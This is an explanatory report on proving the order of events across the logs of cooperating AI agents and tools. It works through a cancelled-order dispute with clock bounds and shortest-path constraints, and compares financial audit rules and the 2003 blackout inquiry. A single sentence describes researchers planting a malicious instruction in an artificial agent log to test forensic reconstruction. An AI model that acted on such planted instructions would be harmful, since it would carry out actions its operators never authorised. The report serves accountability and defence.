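|---|---|---|---|
| AEP (Wang and colleagues) | Lamport-style clock and signed sequence numbers | 4, 16 and 64 simulated agents | Task quality and security, not ordering |
| Agent Operating System (Sharma and Shah) | Uncertainty intervals, then causal links | None | None |
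| Global timeline (Srivastava) | Anchors, then sorting within batches | Up to 50,000 artificial events on a laptop | 47 ms to build the largest Merkle tree |
| Black box (Brömme) | Numbered and hash-linked events | None | None |
| Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | Hash chain, counter and parent hash | Artificial logs and 38 real events | 48 µs per event; all tested tampering detected |
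| Sello (Figuera) | Receiver's timestamp and public log's time | Up to 1,000 receipts per run, with a simulated log | 0.45 ms to create a receipt, 0.28 ms to check it |
| Chrono (Sun and colleagues) | Counters with proofs | Servers in five regions | 1% to 38% longer waits with one requester |

These results measure the overhead of keeping records more than the accuracy of the event order. Bindschaedler and colleagues came closest to testing a reconstruction. They planted a malicious instruction in an artificial log and found that searches of the structured records recovered the whole chain of resulting events, while searches of plain text did not. But one program generated all the timestamps, so the test didn't include clocks that disagreed.

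### Agent steps and tool calls

An agent that plans, reads documents and revises its answer may spend many seconds on one step, then make several tool calls almost simultaneously.

The sum-of-bounds rule applies to the gap between timestamps, which clock errors can make smaller than the real gap by up to the sum of the bounds. Sorting by timestamp therefore always gives the right order if the real gap exceeds the sum, but the order is guaranteed to be provable from the timestamps only if the real gap exceeds twice the sum. The table applies this to three illustrative gaps between unconnected events, assuming that the clocks have equal error bounds and that the timestamps are precise enough to ignore rounding.

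| Events | Real gap | Bound for a correct sort | Bound for certain proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions by two agents | 4 s | under 2 s | under 1 s |
| Tool calls by two agents | 10 ms | under 5 ms | under 2.5 ms |
| Parallel calls reaching two tools | 0.2 ms | under 0.1 ms | under 0.05 ms |

Ordinary NTP is easily good enough for the first case and may be good enough for the second. The third needs a clock like Amazon's best.

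Better clocks don't help if the log doesn't show when the model could read a message. A language model works from the input it had at the start of a step. Suppose B's model starts a step at noon, a cancellation reaches B's server one second later, and the model produces a tool call two seconds after that. The server had the cancellation before the call, but the model may not have seen it until its next step. An investigator needs to know both when the message arrived and when the software added it to the model's input. She would draw different conclusions about the supplier if the model had read the cancellation and ignored it than if the software had never shown it.

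### Which financial rules would work for agents

Figuera lists a draft internet specification for auditing financial trades, but none of the 2026 proposals tests whether the EU or US clock rules meet the needs of agents. The comparison here is this report's own analysis.

A common reference time is the easiest part to copy. UTC is available everywhere, and rented servers can already stay within a millisecond of it. *Accurate Distributed Tracing for Large-Scale AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends hybrid logical clocks as a fallback where several data centres have neither PTP nor satellite time, and a field in the record that names the timestamp's source. The agents' operators would also have to agree on how to handle leap seconds.

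Limits on clock error that depend on speed are harder to apply to AI agents. The EU rules classify venues by latency and traders by the type of trading, but one agent may spend ten seconds on a decision and ten milliseconds on a tool call. A limit based on the decisions would be too loose for the calls, so it makes more sense to base it on the agent's fastest exchange with another organisation. Since the less accurate clock largely determines whether anyone can prove the order of two events, a single limit of 1 ms for servers that run agents and tools might be simpler than several categories, and no more expensive for most operators.

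The EU duty to document the recording point would be very useful for AI agents' logs, and it should also cover the moment when a message enters the model's input. The operator should also state whether a "sent" time is recorded before or after the software sends the message.

Periodic clock certification, which US brokers have to provide, is less useful by itself for AI agents, because an agent may run for only a few minutes on a server that its operator rents for an afternoon. A certificate for the platform wouldn't show how far off that server's clock could have been during those minutes, but a measured error bound in each record, such as ClockBound supplies, would.

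Shared identifiers are probably the most valuable feature of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) for agents, but agents would need to record more than brokers do. A broker's report points back to one sender's order, whereas an agent's action may depend on several messages, including one that tells it to stop. If B's call carried only the identifier of the order request, the record would look the same whether or not B had read the cancellation. The agent's software should therefore list the identifiers of all the messages in the model's input, and it should number its own events. Some links between records would still fail, as they did in the CAT's predecessor.

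The central repository is the least suitable feature of the CAT to copy, although it would help investigators find all the records. The CAT is expensive even though it covers only a limited set of firms and products in one country, while agents buy goods, book travel and change software for organisations all over the world. It would be more practical for each organisation to keep its own records in a common format, anchor their hashes and disclose the relevant records in a dispute.

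### Cost, confidentiality and legal authority

At 512 bytes per event, the Agent Flight Recorder would need about 51 megabytes for 100,000 events. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring those events in groups of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Srivastava estimates $1.50 for each anchor on Ethereum. At one anchor a minute, each organisation would pay $2,160 a day. That is about 0.2% of $1 million in daily sales, not under 0.007% as he calculates. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the parties don't need a blockchain if they can agree in advance on an independent timestamping service or public log.

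Confidentiality is a stronger objection. An agent's messages may contain prices, customer details or plans that a company would not put in a shared database. Brömme recommends keeping the messages in the organisation's own storage and publishing only their hashes. A competitor can still work out a short, predictable message from a bare hash by hashing likely messages and comparing the results. Sello encrypts its receipts, but anyone can see which service signed each one and which receipts belong to the same authorisation token. This could reveal how often a company's agent uses a particular supplier.

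In the Agent Flight Recorder, each event has its own encryption key, so an operator can disclose three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. If the operator withholds the keys or has lost the records, the anchored hash proves only that some record existed.

Financial supervisors can demand the records and punish firms that don't keep them, but no authority has comparable powers over all the agents, tools and cloud providers involved in a purchase. Figuera acknowledges that services have no inherent reason to issue receipts and that none had adopted Sello when he wrote. A dishonest operator has a reason not to issue receipts, since a missing one is harder to use as evidence against it than a signed one.

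Contracts could fill part of the gap. As a condition of trading, the buyer could require the supplier's agent to acknowledge messages, number its events, record its clock error and keep the logs for an agreed period. But in the case of the cancelled order, the most accurate clock belongs to T, whose operator may have a contract only with the supplier. Unless that contract gives the buyer access to T's records, the buyer could be entitled to see only B's log, which records times in whole seconds, and not T's microsecond timestamps.

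## Merging the logs: from timestamps to a proved order

An investigator who can obtain the logs of A, B and T can work out which orders of events are possible without first deciding which clock to believe. She writes down what each entry rules out and combines these limits.

### What to collect before merging

She first stores the files exactly as the operators supplied them, calculates a hash of each, and makes every conversion in a copy. Anyone who doubts her result can then repeat it from the originals. For each log she records:

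- the clock bound, and whether the operator only declared it or measured it near the time of the incident
- the granularity, and whether the software truncates or rounds
- the recording point, and whether the software reads the clock before or after a message leaves
- any steps in the time program's log
- how entries identify messages, and whether a retry keeps the same identifier.

An operator who can't state a clock bound leaves it out instead of guessing. The messages may supply one, as they do for B.

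### From timestamps to inequalities

Let t(e) be the true time of event e, in seconds after 10:00:00 UTC. If the software truncates the timestamp s to steps of g, and the clock is within E of UTC, the uncertainty interval is

s − E ≤ t(e) < s + g + E

For software that rounds, the interval runs from s − g/2 − E to s + g/2 + E. The table applies the truncation formula to the cancelled order, assuming that A's and T's logs truncate as B's does.

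| Event | Earliest (s) | Latest (s) |
|---|---|---|
| a1: A sends the order request | 0.070 | 0.171 |
| a2: A sends the cancellation | 0.900 | 1.001 |
| b1: B receives the order request | −0.100 | 1.100 |
| b2: B sends its call to the tool | 0.900 | 2.100 |
| b3: B receives the cancellation | 0.900 | 2.100 |
| t1: T queues the call | 0.849 | 0.851 |
| t2: T executes the order | 3.399 | 3.401 |

B's two disputed events have identical intervals, so their timestamps alone can't show which came first. The intervals also have T queuing the call before B sent it, which is impossible.

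Separate intervals waste some of the evidence, because they allow each event its own clock error. Events on one clock within a few seconds share nearly the same offset. The investigator therefore treats each party's offset as a single unknown, θ. The clock's reading at event e is t(e) + θ, so

s ≤ t(e) + θ < s + g

The method below needs limits on the difference between two unknowns, and this is a limit on a sum. She solves that by writing z for −θ. In practical terms, z is the true time at which the party's clock read 10:00:00. For a clock that is 149 ms fast, z is −0.149. All the evidence then takes one of four forms:

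| Evidence | Inequality |
|---|---|
| Clock bound | −E ≤ z ≤ E |
| Timestamp | s ≤ t(e) − z < s + g |
| Local order (e before f in one party's log) | t(e) < t(f) |
| Message edge | t(sending) + τ ≤ t(receipt) |

Here τ is the shortest time the message could have taken. If that time is unknown, τ can be any tiny positive number. If the parties used vector clocks, those add more inequalities of the local-order kind.

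### Adding up the limits

Each inequality puts an upper limit on how much later one thing was than another, and such limits add up. If x is at most 0.3 s later than y, and y is at least 0.5 s earlier than v, then x is at least 0.2 s earlier than v:

x − y ≤ 0.3 and y − v ≤ −0.5, so x − v ≤ −0.2

The investigator can draw every unknown as a point and add a point with value zero for true 10:00:00. For each limit x − y ≤ w, she draws an arrow from y to x with length w, which may be negative. A chain of limits is then a path, and the shortest path from one point to another gives the tightest limit on their difference that the evidence supports.

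If the shortest path from event f to event e has a negative length, e certainly came before f. If the shortest path length isn't negative in either direction, the evidence doesn't establish which event came first.

A path that returns to its starting point with a negative total is a *negative cycle*. It would mean that an event happened before itself, so at least one record, message match or clock bound on the cycle must be false. The investigator has to resolve these contradictions before reading any other result, because each extra trip round the cycle makes a path shorter, and the calculation could then "prove" that each of two events happened before the other.

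The standard Floyd–Warshall algorithm finds all the shortest paths and detects any negative cycle in about n³ steps for n points. The cancelled order has 11 points (seven events, three clocks and true 10:00:00), so it takes about 1,331 steps. A thousand points would take about a billion steps, which a laptop can still run quickly.

### The contradiction between B and T

With every declared bound included, the calculation finds a negative cycle. It consists of five limits.

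| Evidence | Limit | Length (s) |
|---|---|---|
| T's clock bound | T's clock reached 10:00:00 at most 1 ms after the true time | +0.001 |
| T's timestamp | T queued the call at most 0.850001 s after that | +0.850001 |
| Message m3 | B sent the call before T queued it | just under 0 |
| B's timestamp | B's clock had reached 10:00:00 at least 1 s before B sent the call | −1.000 |
| B's declared bound | True 10:00:00 came at most 0.1 s after B's clock reached it | +0.100 |
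| Total | | −0.049 |

The chain starts and ends at true 10:00:00, yet it places that moment 49 ms before itself. The investigator can't tell from the arithmetic which link is false and has to look for other evidence. B's clock may have been outside its bound, or B's software may have read the clock at least 49 ms after sending the call. T's clock may have been 50 ms slow, which is fifty times its bound, or the investigator may have matched T's entry to the wrong call.

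T's synchronisation log can rule out an error in T's clock, and the message identifiers can confirm the match. If B's operator also shows that the software reads the clock before sending, the only remaining explanation is an error in B's clock. That clock read at least 10:00:01.000 when B sent the call, but the true time was before 10:00:00.851, so it was at least 149 ms fast, which exceeds the declared bound of 100 ms.

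She now deletes B's bound and runs the calculation again. There is no negative cycle this time, and the remaining evidence also limits the error from above. When B received the order request, its clock had not yet reached 10:00:01. A had sent that request no earlier than 0.070 s. If B's offset was constant, it was therefore less than 930 ms:

0.149 ≤ θ < 0.930

### B placed the order first

The answer to the dispute is a chain of four steps:

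t(b2) < t(t1) < 0.851 < 0.900 ≤ t(a2) < t(b3)

B sent its call before T queued it, and T had queued it by 0.851 s. A sent the cancellation no earlier than 0.900 s, and B received it after that. In terms of paths, the limits from b3 back to b2 add up to −0.950 + 0.050 + 0.001 + 0.850001, or about −0.049. B therefore placed the order at least 49 ms before the cancellation arrived, so the supplier doesn't have to explain why B called the tool despite the cancellation.

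This proof doesn't use any of B's timestamps. The investigator doesn't even need B's log, because T's entry identifies the call and B can't have known about a cancellation that A had not yet sent.

The proof relies on T's clock, which is also part of the contradiction. If T's clock was 60 ms slow, T queued the call at 0.910 s. A could then have sent the cancellation at 0.900 s, and B could have received it at 0.903 s and called the tool at 0.906 s. B's clock would still be within its declared bound. The investigator hasn't proved the order until she has checked T's synchronisation log.

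She also needs to know when A's software reads the clock. If it does so 50 ms after the cancellation leaves, the 49 ms margin is gone.

With B's bound removed and its offset constant, the evidence puts all seven events in a single order.

| Place | Event | True time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1: A sends the order request | 0.070 to 0.171 |
| 2 | b1: B receives the order request | 0.070 to 0.851 |
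| 3 | b2: B sends its call to the tool | 0.070 to 0.851 |
| 4 | t1: T queues the call | 0.849 to 0.851 |
| 5 | a2: A sends the cancellation | 0.900 to 1.001 |
| 6 | b3: B receives the cancellation | 0.900 to 1.851 |
| 7 | t2: T executes the order | 3.399 to 3.401 |

B looked guilty because the order was executed late, but the delay came from T's queue, where the call waited for 2.55 seconds. B had, however, received the cancellation by 1.851 s, at least 1.5 seconds before T executed the order, and none of the seven entries records an attempt to withdraw the call. The buyer can still ask whether B should have tried, which depends on the contract and on whether T lets a caller remove a waiting call.

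### When A's clock is less accurate

If A's clock bound were ±200 ms, A could have sent the cancellation as early as 0.750 s. Two histories would then fit every log entry, so the order would be undecided. In one, B calls the tool first, as before. In the other, A's clock is 200 ms fast and B's is 250 ms fast. A sends the cancellation at 0.750 s, B receives it at 0.780 s and calls the tool at 0.800 s, and T queues the call at 0.850 s. The proof works only if A's bound is below about 99 ms, so the case against the supplier depends on how tightly the buyer can bound its own clock's error.

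A single merged list would hide which pairs of events have a proved order, which are undecided and which are contradictory. The investigator should report these three groups separately, along with the assumptions behind them.

| Assumptions | Proved | Undecided | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All declared bounds hold | none usable yet | none usable yet | b2 and t1 |
| B's bound removed, B's offset constant | 21 | 0 | 0 |
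| B's bound removed, B's offset may change but its clock never runs backwards | 20 | 1 (b3 and t2) | 0 |
| B's bound removed, B's offset constant, A's bound ±200 ms | 16 | 5 | 0 |

For each proved pair, she should also give the chain of limits that proves it. Heinzl and Nissl propose a similar "evidence object" for claims about computer intrusions. It contains the derivation, the identifiers of the records used, the rules that turned records into facts, and the assumptions about how the records correspond to real events. None of the systems they surveyed produces one.

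### Why a tie-breaker proves nothing

When two entries have equal timestamps, many tools order them by another column, such as the message identifier. In the cancelled order this would put the receipt of m2 above the sending of m3, so B would appear to have the cancellation when it called the tool. Sorting by the labels b2 and b3 would give the opposite order, which happens to be right, but the labels are no better evidence of order than the message identifiers.

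An investigator who starts from the merged list may unknowingly record such a tie-break as a local-order inequality. If she adds "b3 before b2" to the evidence, it forms a negative cycle with the ±50 ms bound on A's clock, and she may start looking for a clock fault that doesn't exist. With a ±200 ms bound, the false inequality would fit the other evidence without creating a negative cycle, and the calculation would appear to prove that B had ignored the cancellation.

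An entry's position in the original file can be evidence of the order of events if the operator shows that the software wrote each entry as the event happened. Where several parts of a program write to one file through a buffer, the position shows only the order in which the program wrote the entries.

### Clocks that change during the incident

A constant offset is a reasonable assumption for B because the incident lasted under four seconds. Even a clock that gained 500 parts per million, the largest frequency error ntpd can correct, would drift by less than 2 ms in that time. Investigators have to allow for drift when the events span hours or days.

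If ρ is the largest plausible rate error, and a clock without steps gave two events the timestamps s₁ and s₂, the true time between them satisfies, to a close approximation,

(s₂ − s₁)(1 − ρ) − g ≤ t₂ − t₁ ≤ (s₂ − s₁)(1 + ρ) + g

Both sides are limits on a difference, so they fit into the same calculation. The investigator uses them in place of the constant offset.

If a clock was stepped, she gives it one unknown offset before the step and another after it, and drops any local order that rests only on comparing timestamps from before and after the step. B's clock may have been stepped, because it was at least 149 ms fast and software that follows the NTP specification steps a clock when it finds an error above 125 ms. A step between when B received the order request and when it made its call would invalidate the 930 ms limit.

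The main result would hold, because it doesn't use B's clock. B would still have received the cancellation before T executed the order, unless B's clock was about 1.4 seconds slow by then.

### Missing records

Logging software can lose entries when a computer is busy. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) tested tools that record the system calls programs make, and found that existing ones lost between 31% and 98% of the data under heavy load. Overload caused the losses, not an attacker. The researchers' own system, Nitro, lost almost nothing under the same conditions. Servers are often under heavy load during an incident, so an investigator can't assume that their logs are complete.

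In the constraint method, a missing record removes inequalities. Pairs of events whose order she could have proved become undecided, but no false proof is created. In the case of the cancelled order, losing T's log would remove the only evidence of how early B made its call, and losing A's log would remove the only evidence of how late the cancellation was.

Inferring that an event didn't happen because a log has no entry for it is riskier. Suppose B's log had no entry for receiving the cancellation, and the supplier concluded that it never arrived. Heinzl and Nissl warn against this step because "the log records no login" and "there was no login" are different statements, and the second needs evidence that the log is complete for that period. Unbroken sequence numbers would be good evidence if the software assigns them before any entry can get lost. However, a party that falsifies its log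 can number the false entries too.

### Matching messages between organisations

The method depends on pairing each receipt with the right sending. Kwantes and Kleijn (2026), in *Cross-organisational Process Mining from Message Logs*, study this problem for business processes that involve several companies. Process mining reconstructs how a process works from records of its events. Companies are often reluctant to disclose their internal logs, so Kwantes and Kleijn use records that message service providers already collect of the messages between companies. The buyer in the cancelled order might find such a provider easier to approach than T's operator.

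They link only events from the same case, such as those sharing an order number. They use the same links as Lamport's happened-before relation: message edges and each party's local order, taken from its timestamps.

The links between logged events give a partial order only if they contain no cycle. Suppose P's log puts the receipt of m1 before the sending of m2, and Q's log puts the receipt of m2 before the sending of m1. Each message would then have arrived before it was sent. Correcting either clock's offset could not fix this, because the contradiction depends only on the order within each log.

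If m1 and m2 belonged to different cases, the cycle would disappear, even with the same timestamps. Kwantes and Kleijn treat different cases as causally unrelated, which suits process modelling. An investigator should keep the local order across cases, since a cancellation may have a different reference number from the order it cancels.

When receipts have no identifiers, the investigator has to guess which sending each one belongs to. A common guess is first in, first out, which pairs the first receipt with the first sending, and so on. Suppose P sends m1 and then m2, but Q receives m2 first. The correct pairs show that P sent both messages before Q received either. First-in-first-out pairing loses part of that order because it matches Q's first receipt with m1, which allows that receipt to come before P sent m2.

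Kwantes and Kleijn prove that any order this guess implies also follows from the correct pairs. By the time Q has received five messages from P, P must have sent at least five, whichever they were. The argument fails if a message arrives twice or P's log is missing a sending, and the retries and losses described above cause these problems. For example, pairing a receipt with a later retry would make the original sending look irrelevant and the receipt look later than it was.

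Their method needs distinct timestamps within each party's log, which B's log doesn't have, and it doesn't use clock bounds. In the cancelled order, no message connects T queuing the call with A sending the cancellation, so message links alone can't settle the dispute. The clock bounds of A and T establish which of these two events came first.

### How investigators rebuilt the 2003 blackout

Investigators of the August 2003 North American blackout had to order far more events with much worse clocks. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reports more than 800 events, including lines and transformers opening and generators shutting down. Most occurred between 16:06 and 16:12.

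Robertson and Boston, looking back in 2023, put the timestamp discrepancies between control areas (each the responsibility of one grid operator) at several minutes. ENR's *Unreliability Continues to Haunt the Grid* mentions simultaneous events whose recorded times were up to seven minutes apart. Sorting by those timestamps could have placed events from the end of the cascade before the ones that began it.

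The investigators collected more than 10,000 files in one store, including control-room logs, alarm logs, fault-recorder data and phone call transcripts. They met the grid operators three times between August and October to clarify the data and fill gaps. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, reported that the investigators would reconcile the timestamps mainly by cross-checking.

This kind of cross-checking fits the constraint method because two log entries for the same physical event must have the same true time. Suppose one log records the loss of a line at 16:10:38 and another records it at 16:17:38. If the difference comes from the clocks, the second is seven minutes ahead of the first, and the investigator can subtract seven minutes from its other entries. This correction fails if the second timestamp was late because the computer had a backlog, since the delay may have been different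 for the next entry. The investigator can test the correction by checking whether the timestamps of a second shared event also differ by seven minutes.

Some well-synchronised records could serve as fixed points. *Performance of "WAMS East 1" in Providing Dynamic Information* describes how WAMS East, a utility group's measurement system for the eastern grid, continuously recorded synchronised measurements at central locations.

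Reconstructing the sequence still took three months, according to Robertson and Boston, although the Task Force published its first timeline after four weeks. More than 150 people worked on the analysis, according to a presentation by NASPI (2023), a North American initiative for synchronised grid measurements, and a team of six continued for two and a half years.

Access to data was also uneven. The US Department of Energy had legal powers to gather information, but in Canada the Task Force depended on voluntary disclosure. Some control areas had no record of what independent power plants were producing at a given moment, and some operators objected that their data was commercially sensitive.

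In Recommendation 28, the Task Force called on regulators to require GPS-synchronised recorders at every type of facility whose data an investigation might need. It wanted devices to timestamp data at the point of observation, and operators to monitor and calibrate the equipment and keep the data for a minimum period. It considered the cost of synchronising recorders modest.

The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), whose standards were voluntary in 2003, later became a corporation with mandatory standards. It cited Recommendation 28 as part of the background when it asked the US energy regulator to approve PRC-002-2, a standard for recorders. The standard requires recorder clocks to be within 2 ms of UTC, so two timestamps must differ by more than 4 ms, plus any granularity, to prove an order. The 2003 cascade averaged roughly two events a second, so clocks this accurate would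 have settled the order of most pairs, though not those in the fastest bursts.

### Intrusion detectors without a clock bound

Intrusion detection software also combines records from several computers, but its developers rarely provide the figures that the constraint method needs. In their October 2026 survey, Heinzl and Nissl selected 175 papers and checked 160 of them in full. None of the sampled systems has a stated numerical bound on the clock error remaining after synchronisation.

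Six of 29 older papers on combining security alerts recognise the problem. They require synchronised clocks, tolerate some drift or assume a maximum gap, but none gives a number. AIQL, a later system for searching audit records, synchronises its clocks by NTP and checks them against the server, also with no stated bound on the remaining error. OCR-APT, which uses a language model to write an account of an attack, reduces its timestamps to whole seconds.

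An analyst who wants to use such a system's output as evidence has to get E for the machines in her case from the people who run them. Assuming a small value would be unwise. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study by Buchholz and Tjaden in which only about 74% of some 8,000 web servers were within ten seconds of a reference clock, though clocks have probably improved since then.

Late and missing records get even less attention. Of 52 papers on systems that use records from individual computers, four describe a condition or convention for the order in which records arrive. None specifies when its system's conclusions would still hold if records were delayed or lost. Researchers in neighbouring fields have developed methods for checking rules against imprecise timestamps and incomplete logs, but none of the sampled systems uses the methods for imprecise timestamps.

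The survey counts papers, not installed products, and its authors searched each text by keyword, then read the matching passages. An operator may know a clock bound that no paper mentions, and the search may have missed a bound that was worded unusually. In one of the older systems, King and colleagues followed recorded network packets from one machine to the next, so the order between computers came from message edges and didn't depend on either machine's clock.
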